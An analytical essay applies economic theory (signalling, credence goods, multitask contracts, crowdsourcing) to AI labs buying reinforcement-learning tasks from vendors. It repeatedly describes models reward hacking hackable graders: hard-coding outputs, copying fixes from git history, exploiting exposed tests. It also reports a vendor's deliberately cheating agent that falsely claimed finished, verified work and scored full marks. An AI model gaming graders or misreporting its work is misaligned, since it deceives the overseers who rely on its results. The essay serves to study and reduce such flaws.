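A seller can convince buyers of its quality only by doing something that a worse seller would find too expensive to imitate. Economists call this signalling, and *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applied it to education. In Spence's model, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Education doesn't make people more productive, but productive people find it easier to get. If employers pay educated workers more, productive people study and the others decide that it isn't worth the effort, which confirms employers' belief that educated workers are more productive.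 The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that this works only if the signal is sufficiently harder for the less productive group to acquire.

A vendor can send an equivalent signal by training a model on its own tasks and publishing the improvement. Suppose labs pay $2,000 a task to vendors that publish a gain and nothing to the rest. On an order of 500 tasks, before the cost of the demonstration, a vendor of robust tasks would make a profit of $400,000 and a vendor of hackable tasks $900,000. Labs can use the signal to tell the two apart only if a convincing gain costs the vendor of robust tasks less than $400,000 and the vendor of hackable tasks more than $900,000.

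Several vendors use this signal. The startup Reific makes environments that feed live data to an agent while it works. In November 2026 it announced that training an open model on them had raised the share of unseen tasks the model fully solved from 25.6% to 39.5%, according to TrustList's *Reific* (2026). Surge AI's sales page, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, advertises "published gains on public benchmarks".

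A gain like this is evidence that the tasks teach something, because impossible tasks and erratic graders would not produce it reliably. It is much weaker evidence that the tasks are hard to hack. If the vendor measures the gain on new tasks with the same kind of grader, a model that has learned to fool the grader will also score higher. A model that still solved 25.6% of the tasks honestly but had learned to cheat on 19% of the others would also rise to 39.5%. There is no sign that this happened at Reific, but 19% is plausible, since Zeng and colleagues measured 22% when they told models to cheat.

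Hackable tasks might even make the demonstration cheaper, since a shortcut is often easier to learn than the intended skill. The signal would then fail Spence's condition, because the worse vendor could send it at lower cost.

A gain on someone else's benchmark is harder to fake with a shortcut that works only on the vendor's own graders. But public benchmarks contain hackable tasks too, and habits such as hard-coding outputs can carry over to them. The gain is also an average, so a delivery with many sound tasks can raise the score even if some of its tasks teach cheating. Vendors can also influence the choice of benchmark. seanzcai accuses large data companies of creating unrealistic evaluations and then selling the data that raises scores on them. According to seanzcai, when a model already does well, these companies make the evaluation harder so that there seems to be more data left to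 buy.

Surge AI makes a stronger offer to selected labs: "Train first. Pay if it works." A lab can train on a full dataset, evaluate the resulting model itself and pay only if the measures it cares about improve. This offer is more expensive for a vendor with bad tasks than for one with good tasks, because the vendor with bad tasks might not be paid at all. It would reveal hackable tasks only if the lab's evaluation distinguishes cheating from real work, and the lab pays for the compute whether or not it buys the data.

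Some good vendors may not need to signal. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) studies a version of Spence's market in which some employers can partly judge workers for themselves. Some productive workers then skip the education and go to those employers. Similarly, a lab that is good at testing tasks could find careful vendors that have published nothing. Labs with weaker tests would then choose from the remaining vendors, and might be the most impressed by a published gain.

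### A growing market with bad tasks in it

The market has not collapsed. Sacra estimates that Fleet, which builds replicas of business software, was earning at a rate of $60 million a year in April 2026, up from $1 million in 2025. The host of Foody's Sequoia Capital talk said Mercor's annual revenue rate had risen from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months.

This growth counts against the extreme form of Akerlof's argument, but it doesn't show that the tasks are good. If a robust task were worth $10,000 to a lab instead of $2,000, the lab would break even with only 29% of tasks robust, even if each of the others wasted $2,400 of compute. Hackable tasks also often have some value. If they wasted no compute, the break-even share would be 60% if they were worthless, but 20% if they kept half the value of a robust $2,000 task. A lab can therefore have good reason to keep buying even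 when most tasks on the market are flawed.

There are signs that labs have partly retreated from buying finished environments. In January 2026 seanzcai wrote that many top labs had come to prefer raw data, such as records of how professionals work, because environments from newer vendors were so poor. Those labs build the tasks themselves. This resembles Akerlof's buyers leaving a market where they cannot judge quality, although Fleet's growth shows that labs still bought many finished environments.

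Akerlof's explanation of why careful work earns too little fits this market well, because a lab won't pay for extra checking it can't see. His prediction that good sellers leave fits less well, since labs can compare vendors over many deliveries and vendors can change how carefully they work. A vendor that could make robust tasks is more likely to stay and check them less carefully, so bad tasks replace good ones within that vendor's deliveries.

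## Can a lab tell after training whether a task was good?

A lab can reward careful vendors only if it eventually finds out which ones were careful. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they learn by consuming them. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as car repairs, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, 2011).

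A training task can belong to any of these groups, depending on what is wrong with it. If the online shop's environment crashes on launch, the lab sees the problem within minutes, before any training. A database that mixes up orders only when hundreds of rollouts run at once is an experience defect. So is a hackable grader, if the model exploits it often enough during training for someone to notice. But suppose the model exploits the grader in only a handful of rollouts and becomes slightly more inclined to guess which inputs the tests use. Thousands of other tasks are changing the model's behavior at the same time, so the lab may never trace the habit to this one.

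Vendors have the strongest reason to fix the defects that buyers can see. 硅星人 reports that in 2025 system faults often stopped models from finishing tasks, and that running many tasks at once could crash an environment. By late 2026 teams ran into these problems much less often. Reward hacking, which is harder to see, was still the main worry among the people Barber and Denain interviewed.

A defect can also move to a different group as buyers' tools improve. The wrong answers in FrontierMath were close to credence defects until AI made it practical to check hundreds of research-level problems.

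### Tracing a score back to a vendor

Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 tasks from many vendors, and the finished model hard-codes answers more often than its predecessor. All the tasks changed the same weights, so the lab can't tell from the weights which tasks caused the increase. The most direct test is an ablation, in which the lab repeats the run without one vendor's tasks and compares the two models.

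The comparison is noisy, because two runs on identical tasks produce different models. Chance affects which rollouts succeed early, and those successes affect what the model tries next. Suppose the benchmark scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the vendor supplied 500 of the 10,000 tasks. If the full set raises the score by 6 points and every task contributes equally, dropping this vendor lowers the score by 0.3 points, which is less than one standard deviation.

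The lab wants an 80% chance of detecting this effect (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the vendor makes no difference. The number of runs it needs in each arm, with and without the vendor's tasks, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.3² ≈ 44.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Judging one vendor therefore takes 88 runs. The number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

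| Effect of dropping the vendor | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 0.3 points | 44 |
| 0.1 points | about 390 |

These numbers are for a lab that already knows how much its runs vary. The standard deviation of 0.5 is also optimistic. Testing a model once on each of 500 problems can by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points, and the lab would have to repeat the whole test about 20 times to bring that down to 0.5.

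Mechanize projected a compute cost of $480 per task for one run. At that rate, training on 10,000 tasks costs $4.8 million, and 88 runs cost $422 million. At $10 per task, the bottom of Redwood Research's range, 88 runs still cost $8.8 million. The vendor's 500 tasks cost $1 million at $2,000 each, so a lab would spend many times the price of the order to find out whether it was worth buying.

With only one run per arm, there is a 34% chance that the model trained without the vendor's tasks scores higher, even though those tasks helped. If each of the 500 tasks contributes equally to the 0.3-point gain, detecting the effect of a single task would take about 11 million runs per arm.

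A lab can learn more from each training run by testing all its vendors together. Labs work with 20 to 30 vendors because they doubt that any one supplier can raise its output without losing quality, according to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser. With 25 vendors, dropping one at a time takes 44 runs on the full set and 44 for each vendor dropped, or 1,144 in total. If the lab trains each model on a different half of the vendors, every run provides information about all 25, and about 88 runs are enough. But this works only if the vendors' contributions simply add up. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the lab should also expect one or two of the 25 vendors to appear to matter when none does.

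The separate effects of different vendors' tasks often don't sum to their combined effect. If two vendors both sell tasks that teach the model to repair checkout bugs, dropping either vendor may change nothing, even though dropping both would hurt the model's performance. An ablation that removes one vendor at a time would then make each look useless.

An ablation also shows only how the tasks affect the benchmark score. If hard-coding also works on the benchmark, dropping a vendor whose tasks teach hard-coding lowers the score, and the lab concludes that the tasks were good. To discover the damage, the lab would need a separate measure of cheating and enough runs to detect a change in it.

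### Cheaper ways to assign credit and blame

Labs can save money by training a small model on the vendor's tasks first. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, reports that labs often judge a delivery by eye or by a quick run on a very small model. It adds that one lab often calls a batch good after training on it while another calls the same batch bad.

Both labs may be right in such a case, since a batch that fills a gap in one model can be redundant for another. Noise could also explain the disagreement. If the batch truly adds 0.3 points at both labs and each runs one comparison with the standard deviation above, they will disagree 45% of the time about whether it helps.

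In a hackable task, a small model may also never find a shortcut that the lab's main model would find, since even strong models differ widely in how many tasks they can hack. And if the small model fails a hard task in every rollout, it learns nothing from the task, so the lab cannot measure the task's effect.

Reward curves take almost no extra work, because training already produces the data. For each task, the lab plots the share of rollouts that passed in each round. A sudden jump may mean that the model has found a shortcut or that it has learned the skill. Small jumps are hard to distinguish from chance. With 32 rollouts a round, a measured pass rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the model learned to hard-code on another vendor's tasks, its curve for the shop task may start high and look like an easy task's.

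Data attribution estimates each task's influence from a single run. At every training step, a task pushes the weights in some direction, which is called its gradient. The lab separately computes the direction that would make the model hard-code more often. In the simplest version, the task's influence on hard-coding at that step is

step size × (task's direction · hard-coding direction).

The dot product multiplies the two directions component by component and adds up the results. A positive number means the task made hard-coding more likely. Adding these numbers over all the steps gives each task a score, which the lab can use to choose which tasks people should read.

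This method is less reliable in reinforcement learning than in training on fixed text, because the model generates the attempts it learns from. If the shop task teaches hard-coding in the first round, the model will try it on other tasks in the second, and when it succeeds, the method will attribute much of the habit to those tasks instead. The method also works only if the lab has already noticed the habit and has examples of it.

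A lab can also lose track of where its tasks came from. 硅星人 reports that a lab may buy 100,000 items of data and turn them into 300,000 by changing their form. A flaw in one item can then appear in several versions, and the lab can trace it to a vendor only if it recorded which original each version came from.

### Ablations and blacklists in China

Some Chinese labs have nevertheless begun to judge vendors by the results of training. In early November 2026, 硅星人 reported that labs had started to calculate the return on their data spending and run ablations, and were blacklisting suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. Later that month, Huxiu reported that buyers were testing whether each supplier's data improved the model, and were permanently removing the bad suppliers. The second account repeats several facts from the first, so the two are not fully independent, and both rely heavily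 on unnamed insiders.

Such tests are more practical than the 88-run example suggests, because Chinese labs often train for one field at a time. According to Huxiu, 10,000 to 100,000 very good items can visibly improve a model in a field such as contract review within weeks or days, and labs then merge the specialised models into one. A vendor that supplies most of the data for a field should change that field's score by several points, so a few runs are enough to show whether it does.

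硅星人 describes a team that divides its model's abilities into more than 20 basic skills and 80 to 90 areas of use. Researchers add data for one ability, adjust the mixture and check which scores have changed. The lab can then find a vendor's effect more easily by looking at the score the data should improve. If the team instead searches all 90 scores at a 5% false-alarm rate, it will find four or five false changes on average even when the data had no effect.

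Ablations of this kind can expose a vendor that delivers mostly filler. Huxiu describes subcontractors who polish the first 5% of a delivery and generate the rest with scripts, because labs usually check only 3 to 5%. A sample from the front would look excellent, but training on the full delivery would produce little improvement.

They are much worse at judging a vendor whose tasks make a small difference. Suppose a lab runs one comparison per vendor and drops every vendor whose data shows no gain. It would have a 34% chance of wrongly dropping a vendor that adds 0.3 points, and only a 50% chance of dropping one that adds nothing. Two such reviews would remove 56% of the vendors that add 0.3 points. A vendor that adds 2 points would almost always be kept. Permanent removal therefore gives vendors a good reason to avoid delivering junk, but little reason to spend four more hours looking for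 shortcuts in each task.

### What experiments with credence goods found

If a lab can't judge a task even after training on it, the closest economic theory is about experts such as mechanics, who both diagnose a problem and sell the repair. A mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or charge for work they didn't do (overcharging).

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out conditions under which a market prevents these abuses. Customers must be alike, and a customer who accepts an expert's diagnosis must also buy the treatment from that expert. The market also needs liability, verifiability, or both. Under liability, the seller has to deliver a treatment that solves the problem. Under verifiability, the customer can check which treatment the seller provided, but not whether it was the right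 one. An earlier version of the paper (2001) derives the various failures described in the literature by relaxing one condition at a time.

A numerical example shows why either rule is enough in theory. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to its owner. A simple repair costs the mechanic $200 and a thorough one $600, and half of all cars need the thorough one. If every car gets the right repair, each visit creates an average of $600 in value after repair costs. With neither rule, the mechanic earns most by always doing the simple repair and charging for the thorough one. Half the cars then stay broken, and the average value falls to $300.

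With verifiability, the mechanic can charge $400 for the simple repair and $800 for the thorough one. Each brings a profit of $200, so the mechanic has no reason to choose the wrong one, and customers can work this out from the prices. With liability, the mechanic can charge everyone $600 and will do the simple repair whenever it is enough.

Dulleck and colleagues tested this theory with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers. They switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but could not see how those sellers had treated other buyers. With competition, buyers compared prices and chose among several sellers.

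Liability strongly affected efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, contrary to the theory, and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and produced as much trade as possible, but without liability it did not raise efficiency, because sellers frequently delivered insufficient quality. A lab that has vendors bid against each other may likewise get lower prices but not better tasks.

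In an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, reputation did make sellers deliver better quality, and competition improved it further. That experiment was about experience goods, where the buyer sees the quality after the purchase. This suggests that a vendor's reputation will protect a lab better against unreliable software than against subtle flaws in graders.

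### Where the comparison with mechanics fails

The theory's conditions hold only partly in the market for training tasks. A lab can verify that a vendor delivered 500 tasks with the promised tests, but not that someone spent four hours trying to cheat on each one. Labs also differ in what their models need, and they don't have to stay with one vendor.

The biggest difference between the experiment and the market for training tasks is how liability works. In the experiment, the rules prevented a liable seller from delivering insufficient quality. A contract can only impose a penalty afterwards, and the lab would first have to prove that a task was defective. Even without liability, participants who received insufficient quality could see that they got no value from the purchase, whereas a lab may never notice a defect. The finding that liability works therefore supports stricter contracts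 only for defects that a lab can find and prove.

The seller in the theory also always knows which repair the car needs, while a vendor may not know that a task is hackable. Liability therefore has to discourage fraud and also make the vendor pay for a search that might find nothing.

Hackable tasks better fit a different definition of credence goods, which Dulleck and colleagues mention but don't use. Under that definition, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with tuna supposedly caught without harming dolphins. A lab knows it wants graders that resist cheating. It doesn't need the vendor to diagnose that need, and it usually decides for itself which skills its model lacks.

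But some vendors do have the mechanic's double role, because they write benchmarks and also sell training data for them. Huxiu reports that some data companies make such benchmarks harder by writing graders that reject valid solutions or by combining unrelated tasks into a single long one. A lab that buys the data and runs an ablation on the vendor's benchmark may measure a real gain in a skill that its model didn't need.

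## What happens when vendors are paid for volume and on-time delivery?

A lab that may never learn whether a task was sound has to base its payments on what it can see at delivery, such as the number of tasks, the date and the pass rate.

The link between vendors' pay and volume or on-time delivery is partly inferred, because no lab or vendor has published a contract that pays for volume alone or penalises late delivery. Labs do pay by the task, and Kourabi and Patel report that they buy copies of websites in one-off purchases and reuse them for later models. But a founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could make tasks of the required quality. If labs paid for volume alone, that company could have earned more by shipping worse tasks. A realistic contract therefore probably pays for each task that passes some visible checks.

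### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who do several things for an employer who can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on students' scores in a test of basic skills has a reason to spend more time on those skills and less on creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover. The paper shows that a fixed salary can be the better contract, even when the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

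A simple version of their model, with two kinds of effort, is enough to describe a vendor. Let a₁ be effort on volume, such as writing more tasks and finishing them on time, and let a₂ be effort on integrity, such as looking for shortcuts in the tasks. The lab pays b for each unit of a₁ and nothing for a₂. The vendor still gives integrity some weight, m, out of professional pride or because a scandal could lose it future orders. Its costs are ½(a₁² + a₂²) + γa₁a₂, where γ, here between 0 and 1, measures how much one kind of effort raises the cost of the other. γ is high when the same few engineers write the tasks and look for shortcuts in them.

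The vendor chooses a₁ and a₂ to maximise

b·a₁ + m·a₂ − ½(a₁² + a₂²) − γ·a₁·a₂.

At the best choice, a little more of either effort costs exactly what it brings in, so b = a₁ + γa₂ and m = a₂ + γa₁. Solving these two equations gives

a₁ = (b − γm) / (1 − γ²) and a₂ = (m − γb) / (1 − γ²),

as long as neither is negative. A higher b lowers integrity effort, which reaches zero when b = m/γ.

Suppose γ = 0.5, m = 1, and the lab's useful output is a₁ × a₂. We use the product because the lab gains nothing from many worthless tasks or from careful work that produces no tasks.

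| Pay per unit of volume (b) | Volume effort (a₁) | Integrity effort (a₂) | Useful output | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Raising b from 1 to 2 triples the volume and cuts integrity effort from 0.67 to zero. At b = 1.5, the lab pays three times as much as at b = 1 for the same useful output. So when a lab can measure only volume, a weak incentive can work better than a strong one.

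Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to deadlines. A homeowner who hires a builder to remodel a house wants the work done on time and with attention to detail, which is hard to measure. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract in their model pays a fixed amount with no bonus for finishing on time. They use this to explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where jobs are more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design, which would void a deadline clause.

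The case for fixed pay only partly applies to vendors. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work and will divide it as the employer asks if they have no incentive to do otherwise. But the vendor in the small model writes no tasks when b is 0.5 or less. The closest practical equivalent to fixed pay is cost-plus pricing, in which the lab pays for the vendor's time and expenses. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that Laffont and Tirole had used concerns about quality to help explain cost-plus contracts in procurement.

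A vendor can also weaken the conflict by giving the two kinds of work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured work in one job and the rest in another, and use strong incentives only in the first. A vendor could pay writers for each task and pay a salary to the people who attack the graders. If this lowered γ from 0.5 to 0.1, integrity effort at b = 2 would be 0.81 instead of zero. The owner would still decide how many attackers to employ, and that decision depends on m.

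If better integrity work makes writing easier, γ is negative and the conflict disappears. For example, a vendor might build a tool that generates extra tests, then use it both to draft graders and to find gaps in them. With γ at −0.5, raising b from 1 to 2 would increase integrity effort from 2 to 2.67.

### How bad tasks can meet a lab's targets

The cheapest way to raise a task count is to reuse the same material. In *Auriel's RL Pet Peeves Mini-Series*, Auriel W warns vendors against copying one configuration of three services into every scenario about keeping websites running. Similarly, a vendor could sell the task about the online shop's discount bug 50 times with different products and prices. The lab would count 50 tasks, but its model would learn little from the last 49, and any gap in the first task's tests would recur in the rest.

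A vendor that is running late can meet its deadline by skipping work that leaves no trace in the delivered files, such as reviewing trajectories. Auriel W estimates in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* that a careful review of ten trajectories takes about 90 minutes. At that rate, reviewing ten for each of 500 tasks would take 750 hours, or about one and a half people working full time for a quarter.

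Task collections can be released with obvious gaps. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a large reinforcement learning run, reports that the public collection R2E-Gym included problems with empty instructions. In another, TMax-15K, 982 tasks lacked reference programs they needed. These collections are open, so a sales deadline probably didn't cause the gaps, but a lab that only counted tasks would have included the defective ones. The team behind the run had audited its environments before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

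Difficulty alone is easy to produce, as seanzcai points out. A vendor can make a task difficult by making it impossible. If the shop's repository lacks the file that calculates discounts, every model will fail, and the vendor can present the failures as proof that the task is hard. seanzcai advises buyers to look at many attempts. A model that fails a single attempt can still learn from the task if it has a 30% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, which corresponds to success in about 1.2% of attempts. If it fails 200 times in a row, the task is of little use for training.

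For tasks that no rollout passes, a founder suggested another check to Barber and Denain. A second contractor does a "blind solve", working through the task without seeing the answer. This takes more expert time and shows only that the task is possible, so the grader may still be easy to cheat.

Buyers ask for a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%, but even an impossible task can still reach it if the model takes a shortcut. If the model copies the repair from later commits in 3% of rollouts, a lab that runs 64 rollouts has an 86% chance of seeing at least one pass.

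A minimum pass rate selects for hackable graders among the tasks that the model can't yet solve honestly, even if the vendor doesn't intend it to. A vendor that discards every task the model never passes loses the sound tasks that are still too hard but keeps equally hard ones that have a shortcut. Such shortcuts are fairly common. *Avalon-M1* reports that SWE-Gym left the developers' fixes visible in its Git history, and that SWE-rebench V2 named hidden tests in its feedback to the model.

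The vendor Centific describes an even worse case, in which an agent it had built to cheat did none of the work and wrote one paragraph claiming that everything was finished and verified. The agent earned full marks on four lines of the scoring rubric, while the reference solution got zero on three of those four. Centific writes that without this test, the faulty task would have entered its training data with an ordinary-looking score.

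### How vendors pay contractors

The contractors who write the tasks have their own incentives, which depend on whether the vendor pays them by the hour, by the task or by the accepted answer.

Hourly pay is the best documented of the three because recruiters advertise it. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed 350 open coding roles, typically at $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's website claimed an average of $86 an hour across all fields. These are advertised rates for AI training work in general, so they don't show what people earn for writing reinforcement learning tasks.

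A contractor paid by the hour loses nothing by spending three more hours looking for shortcuts that fool the grader, but may be tempted to work slowly or let a chatbot do the work. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, and that a spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them using AI. Such software can't measure how hard a contractor tried to break a grader.

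Paying contractors per task gives them a reason to hurry. Suppose a vendor pays $600 for a task that takes five hours to write and another five to check thoroughly. A contractor who does both earns $60 an hour, and one who skips the checking earns $120. In an undated guide to pay structures, Mercor warns that contractors paid this way rush through instructions and pick the easiest tasks. It adds that vendors who charge per task have a reason to hire the cheapest labour and do the bare minimum of review.

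The guide, like Mercor's sales page, recommends hourly pay. This suited Mercor, which charged customers a fixed percentage of what contractors earned. But Mercor also admitted that hourly pay can make people inefficient, and that a vendor with a percentage fee may recommend people who are more qualified and more expensive than the job requires.

Datacurve, a vendor of coding data, pays for accepted answers. According to Sacra's *Bounty-Based Coding for Correctness*, it offers bounties to a pool of more than 14,000 vetted engineers, whose work must pass automated tests and then a human review. Sacra argues that this encourages engineers to spend extra time on edge cases. That is plausible for edge cases that the tests or reviewers cover. For the others, an engineer, much like a model in training, gains by getting accepted with as little work as possible. seanzcai says people are even better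 reward hackers than models, especially at $20 an hour.

If the lab pays the vendor per task and the vendor pays contractors by the hour, the vendor bears the cost of every extra hour. Contractors no longer gain by rushing and skipping checks, but the vendor gains by making them rush. It could do this directly by capping the paid time per task, one of the mixed schemes in Mercor's guide, though Mercor warns that such a cap discourages people from taking complex tasks. To remove the vendor's incentive, the lab would have to pay the vendor for time too, and would then bear the risk of slow work itself.

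In its guide, Mercor also suggests adjusting pay per task for quality, but this requires an objective quality score, which Mercor predicts contractors will dispute. Vendors therefore depend on supervision, but a researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain that it is hard to find people to oversee building tasks. "Motivating the contractors and doing the quality control is the grunt work," the researcher said.

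### What field experiments found

No public experiment compares pay schemes for writing training tasks. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the closest test of the theory, in which researchers paid factory workers for quantity and secretly measured quality. They ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five firms in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The firms normally inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them, so workers had little reason to expect that anyone would trace a mistake to them.

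After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. In the bonus round, workers earned extra money for every unit above an hourly target, and this bonus came to about 40% of base pay. In the other round, they received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Inspectors working out of the workers' sight checked every unit.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by an estimated 72.4%. The defect estimate is uncertain because workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, which makes percentage changes hard to measure. The simple averages show a smaller increase, from 1.2% to 1.6% of all possible mistakes. The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, without a significant change in defects once the analysis allowed for differences between workers.

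The bonus still left the factories with more good products, because mistakes were rare. With training tasks, the same response could cost a lab more than it gained. Suppose a vendor delivers 1,000 tasks, of which 20% are hackable, and a bonus raises its output by 16% and the hackable share by a third, to about 27%. The lab then gets 1,160 tasks, with about 51 more robust ones and 109 more hackable ones. If each robust task is worth $2,000 to the lab and every task is priced at $1,600, the lab pays $256,000 for the additional 160 tasks and gets about $102,000 in value from the robust ones, before counting the bonus and any wasted compute.

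Workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage produced 29% more with the bonus, but their defect rate rose by 97%. Those who already earned piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. The final version of the study, published by Hong, Hossain and colleagues in 2018, also found a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a fixed wage.

The likely reason is that the piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. In the model above, each increase in b lowers integrity effort by the same amount until it reaches zero. Hong and colleagues assume that extra effort gets harder more quickly than in that model, so workers who already earn piece rates respond less to a further bonus. Vendors paid per task may be in the same position. A rush bonus might hardly change the quality of their tasks, because they have already cut the checks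 that a lab can't see.

The clearest counterexample comes from an earlier experiment at one of the same factories. Hossain and List gave workers a bonus for quantity in jobs where managers could observe quality, and found no evidence that quality suffered. Hong and colleagues also discuss Lazear's study of workers who installed car windshields for piece rates. Those workers had to replace any defective installation at their own cost, which gave them a reason to be careful.

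Chetty, Saez and Sandor tested payment for on-time delivery in an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which paid peer reviewers to submit their reports before a deadline. The reviewers submitted much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't fall. But their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter. A vendor under a deadline might similarly maintain the parts of a task that a lab can inspect, such as whether the environment starts, and spend less time on the rest.

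Visibility doesn't explain all the results. Experiments in Kenya and India that paid teachers for students' performance found no harm to outcomes the teachers weren't paid for, contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom's own example. In an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, workers on piece rates produced better work than those on a flat wage. Hong and colleagues are cautious about some of these studies because the workers were temporary, but many of the contractors who write training tasks are temporary too.

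The factory experiment may also overstate the danger for established vendors. Each bonus lasted about a day, and the workers knew it was temporary, while an established vendor hopes to sell to the same lab for years.

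## What did outsourced data labeling show about quality control?

Companies outsourced data labeling long before labs bought training tasks. A labeler looks at a photo, a sentence or a chatbot's answer and records what it shows or how good it is. Many early labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses and researchers offer small jobs to anonymous workers, often for a few cents each. Buyers couldn't watch the workers, so they developed statistical methods for catching mistakes.

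### Votes, hidden tests and estimated error rates

The simplest control is to buy the same label several times and take the majority's answer. Suppose three workers each label a photo correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The buyer pays three times as much and cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. In 2008, Snow and colleagues showed that the pooled judgements of non-experts could match those of experts on a range of language tasks. This led many researchers to adopt crowdsourcing, according to Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*

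Voting works much less well if all workers mislabel some of the same photos. In each row of this table, a single worker is right 80% of the time, but the share of mistakes shared by all workers varies.

| Photos that fool every worker | One worker | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90% |
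| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the workers make no other mistakes, so a thousand of them are no more accurate than one. They also agree on every photo, so a buyer who checks only disputed labels will not check any.

Buyers also mix in questions whose answers they already know. If a worker must get at least 7 of 10 hidden yes-or-no questions right, someone who is 80% accurate passes 88% of the time, and someone who clicks at random passes 17%. Requiring 8 correct answers lets through 5% of the random clickers but rejects about a third of the honest workers who are 80% accurate. More questions separate the two groups better, and each costs only a few cents.

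Each worker's accuracy can be estimated without knowing any of the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records. Their method estimates a table of error rates for each worker, such as how often the worker writes "cheetah" when the photo shows a tiger. It alternates between two steps, described in *DawidSkene*, a software guide from the crowdsourcing company Toloka. One step uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each label is to be correct for each photo. The other uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates.

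Suppose the current estimates put Ana's accuracy at 95% and Ben's and Carl's at 60% each. Ana labels a photo "tiger", and the other two label it "cheetah". If the two animals are equally common, the weight for "tiger" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the weight for "cheetah" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the photo shows a tiger is therefore 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%, even though the majority chose "cheetah".

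This method also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl share a misconception about cheetahs, their agreement makes them look accurate and makes Ana, who is right, look careless.

### What higher pay bought

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people did more work when they were paid more, but not better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. They also found that a quota system produced better work for less money than a comparable piece rate. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult task and found that buyers could use financial incentives to trade quality for speed.

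A buyer can instead pay bonuses for good work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomized experiments on which tasks and payment structures make these bonuses effective. But the buyer needs some way to recognise good work before paying a bonus for it. An alternative is to pay workers for predicting their peers' answers, and workers performed best under that scheme in an experiment described in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. The scheme is again weak on the photo that everyone else mislabels, because a worker who recognises the tiger earns more by writing "cheetah".

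### Mistakes that got through

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured how many wrong labels remained in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged suspicious labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where workers reviewed only a sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

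On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody checked the items the algorithm had not flagged. The rate ranged from 0.15% in a collection of handwritten digits to about 10% in a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet, the best-known image collection, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 labels, and the workers confirmed that 2,916 were wrong.

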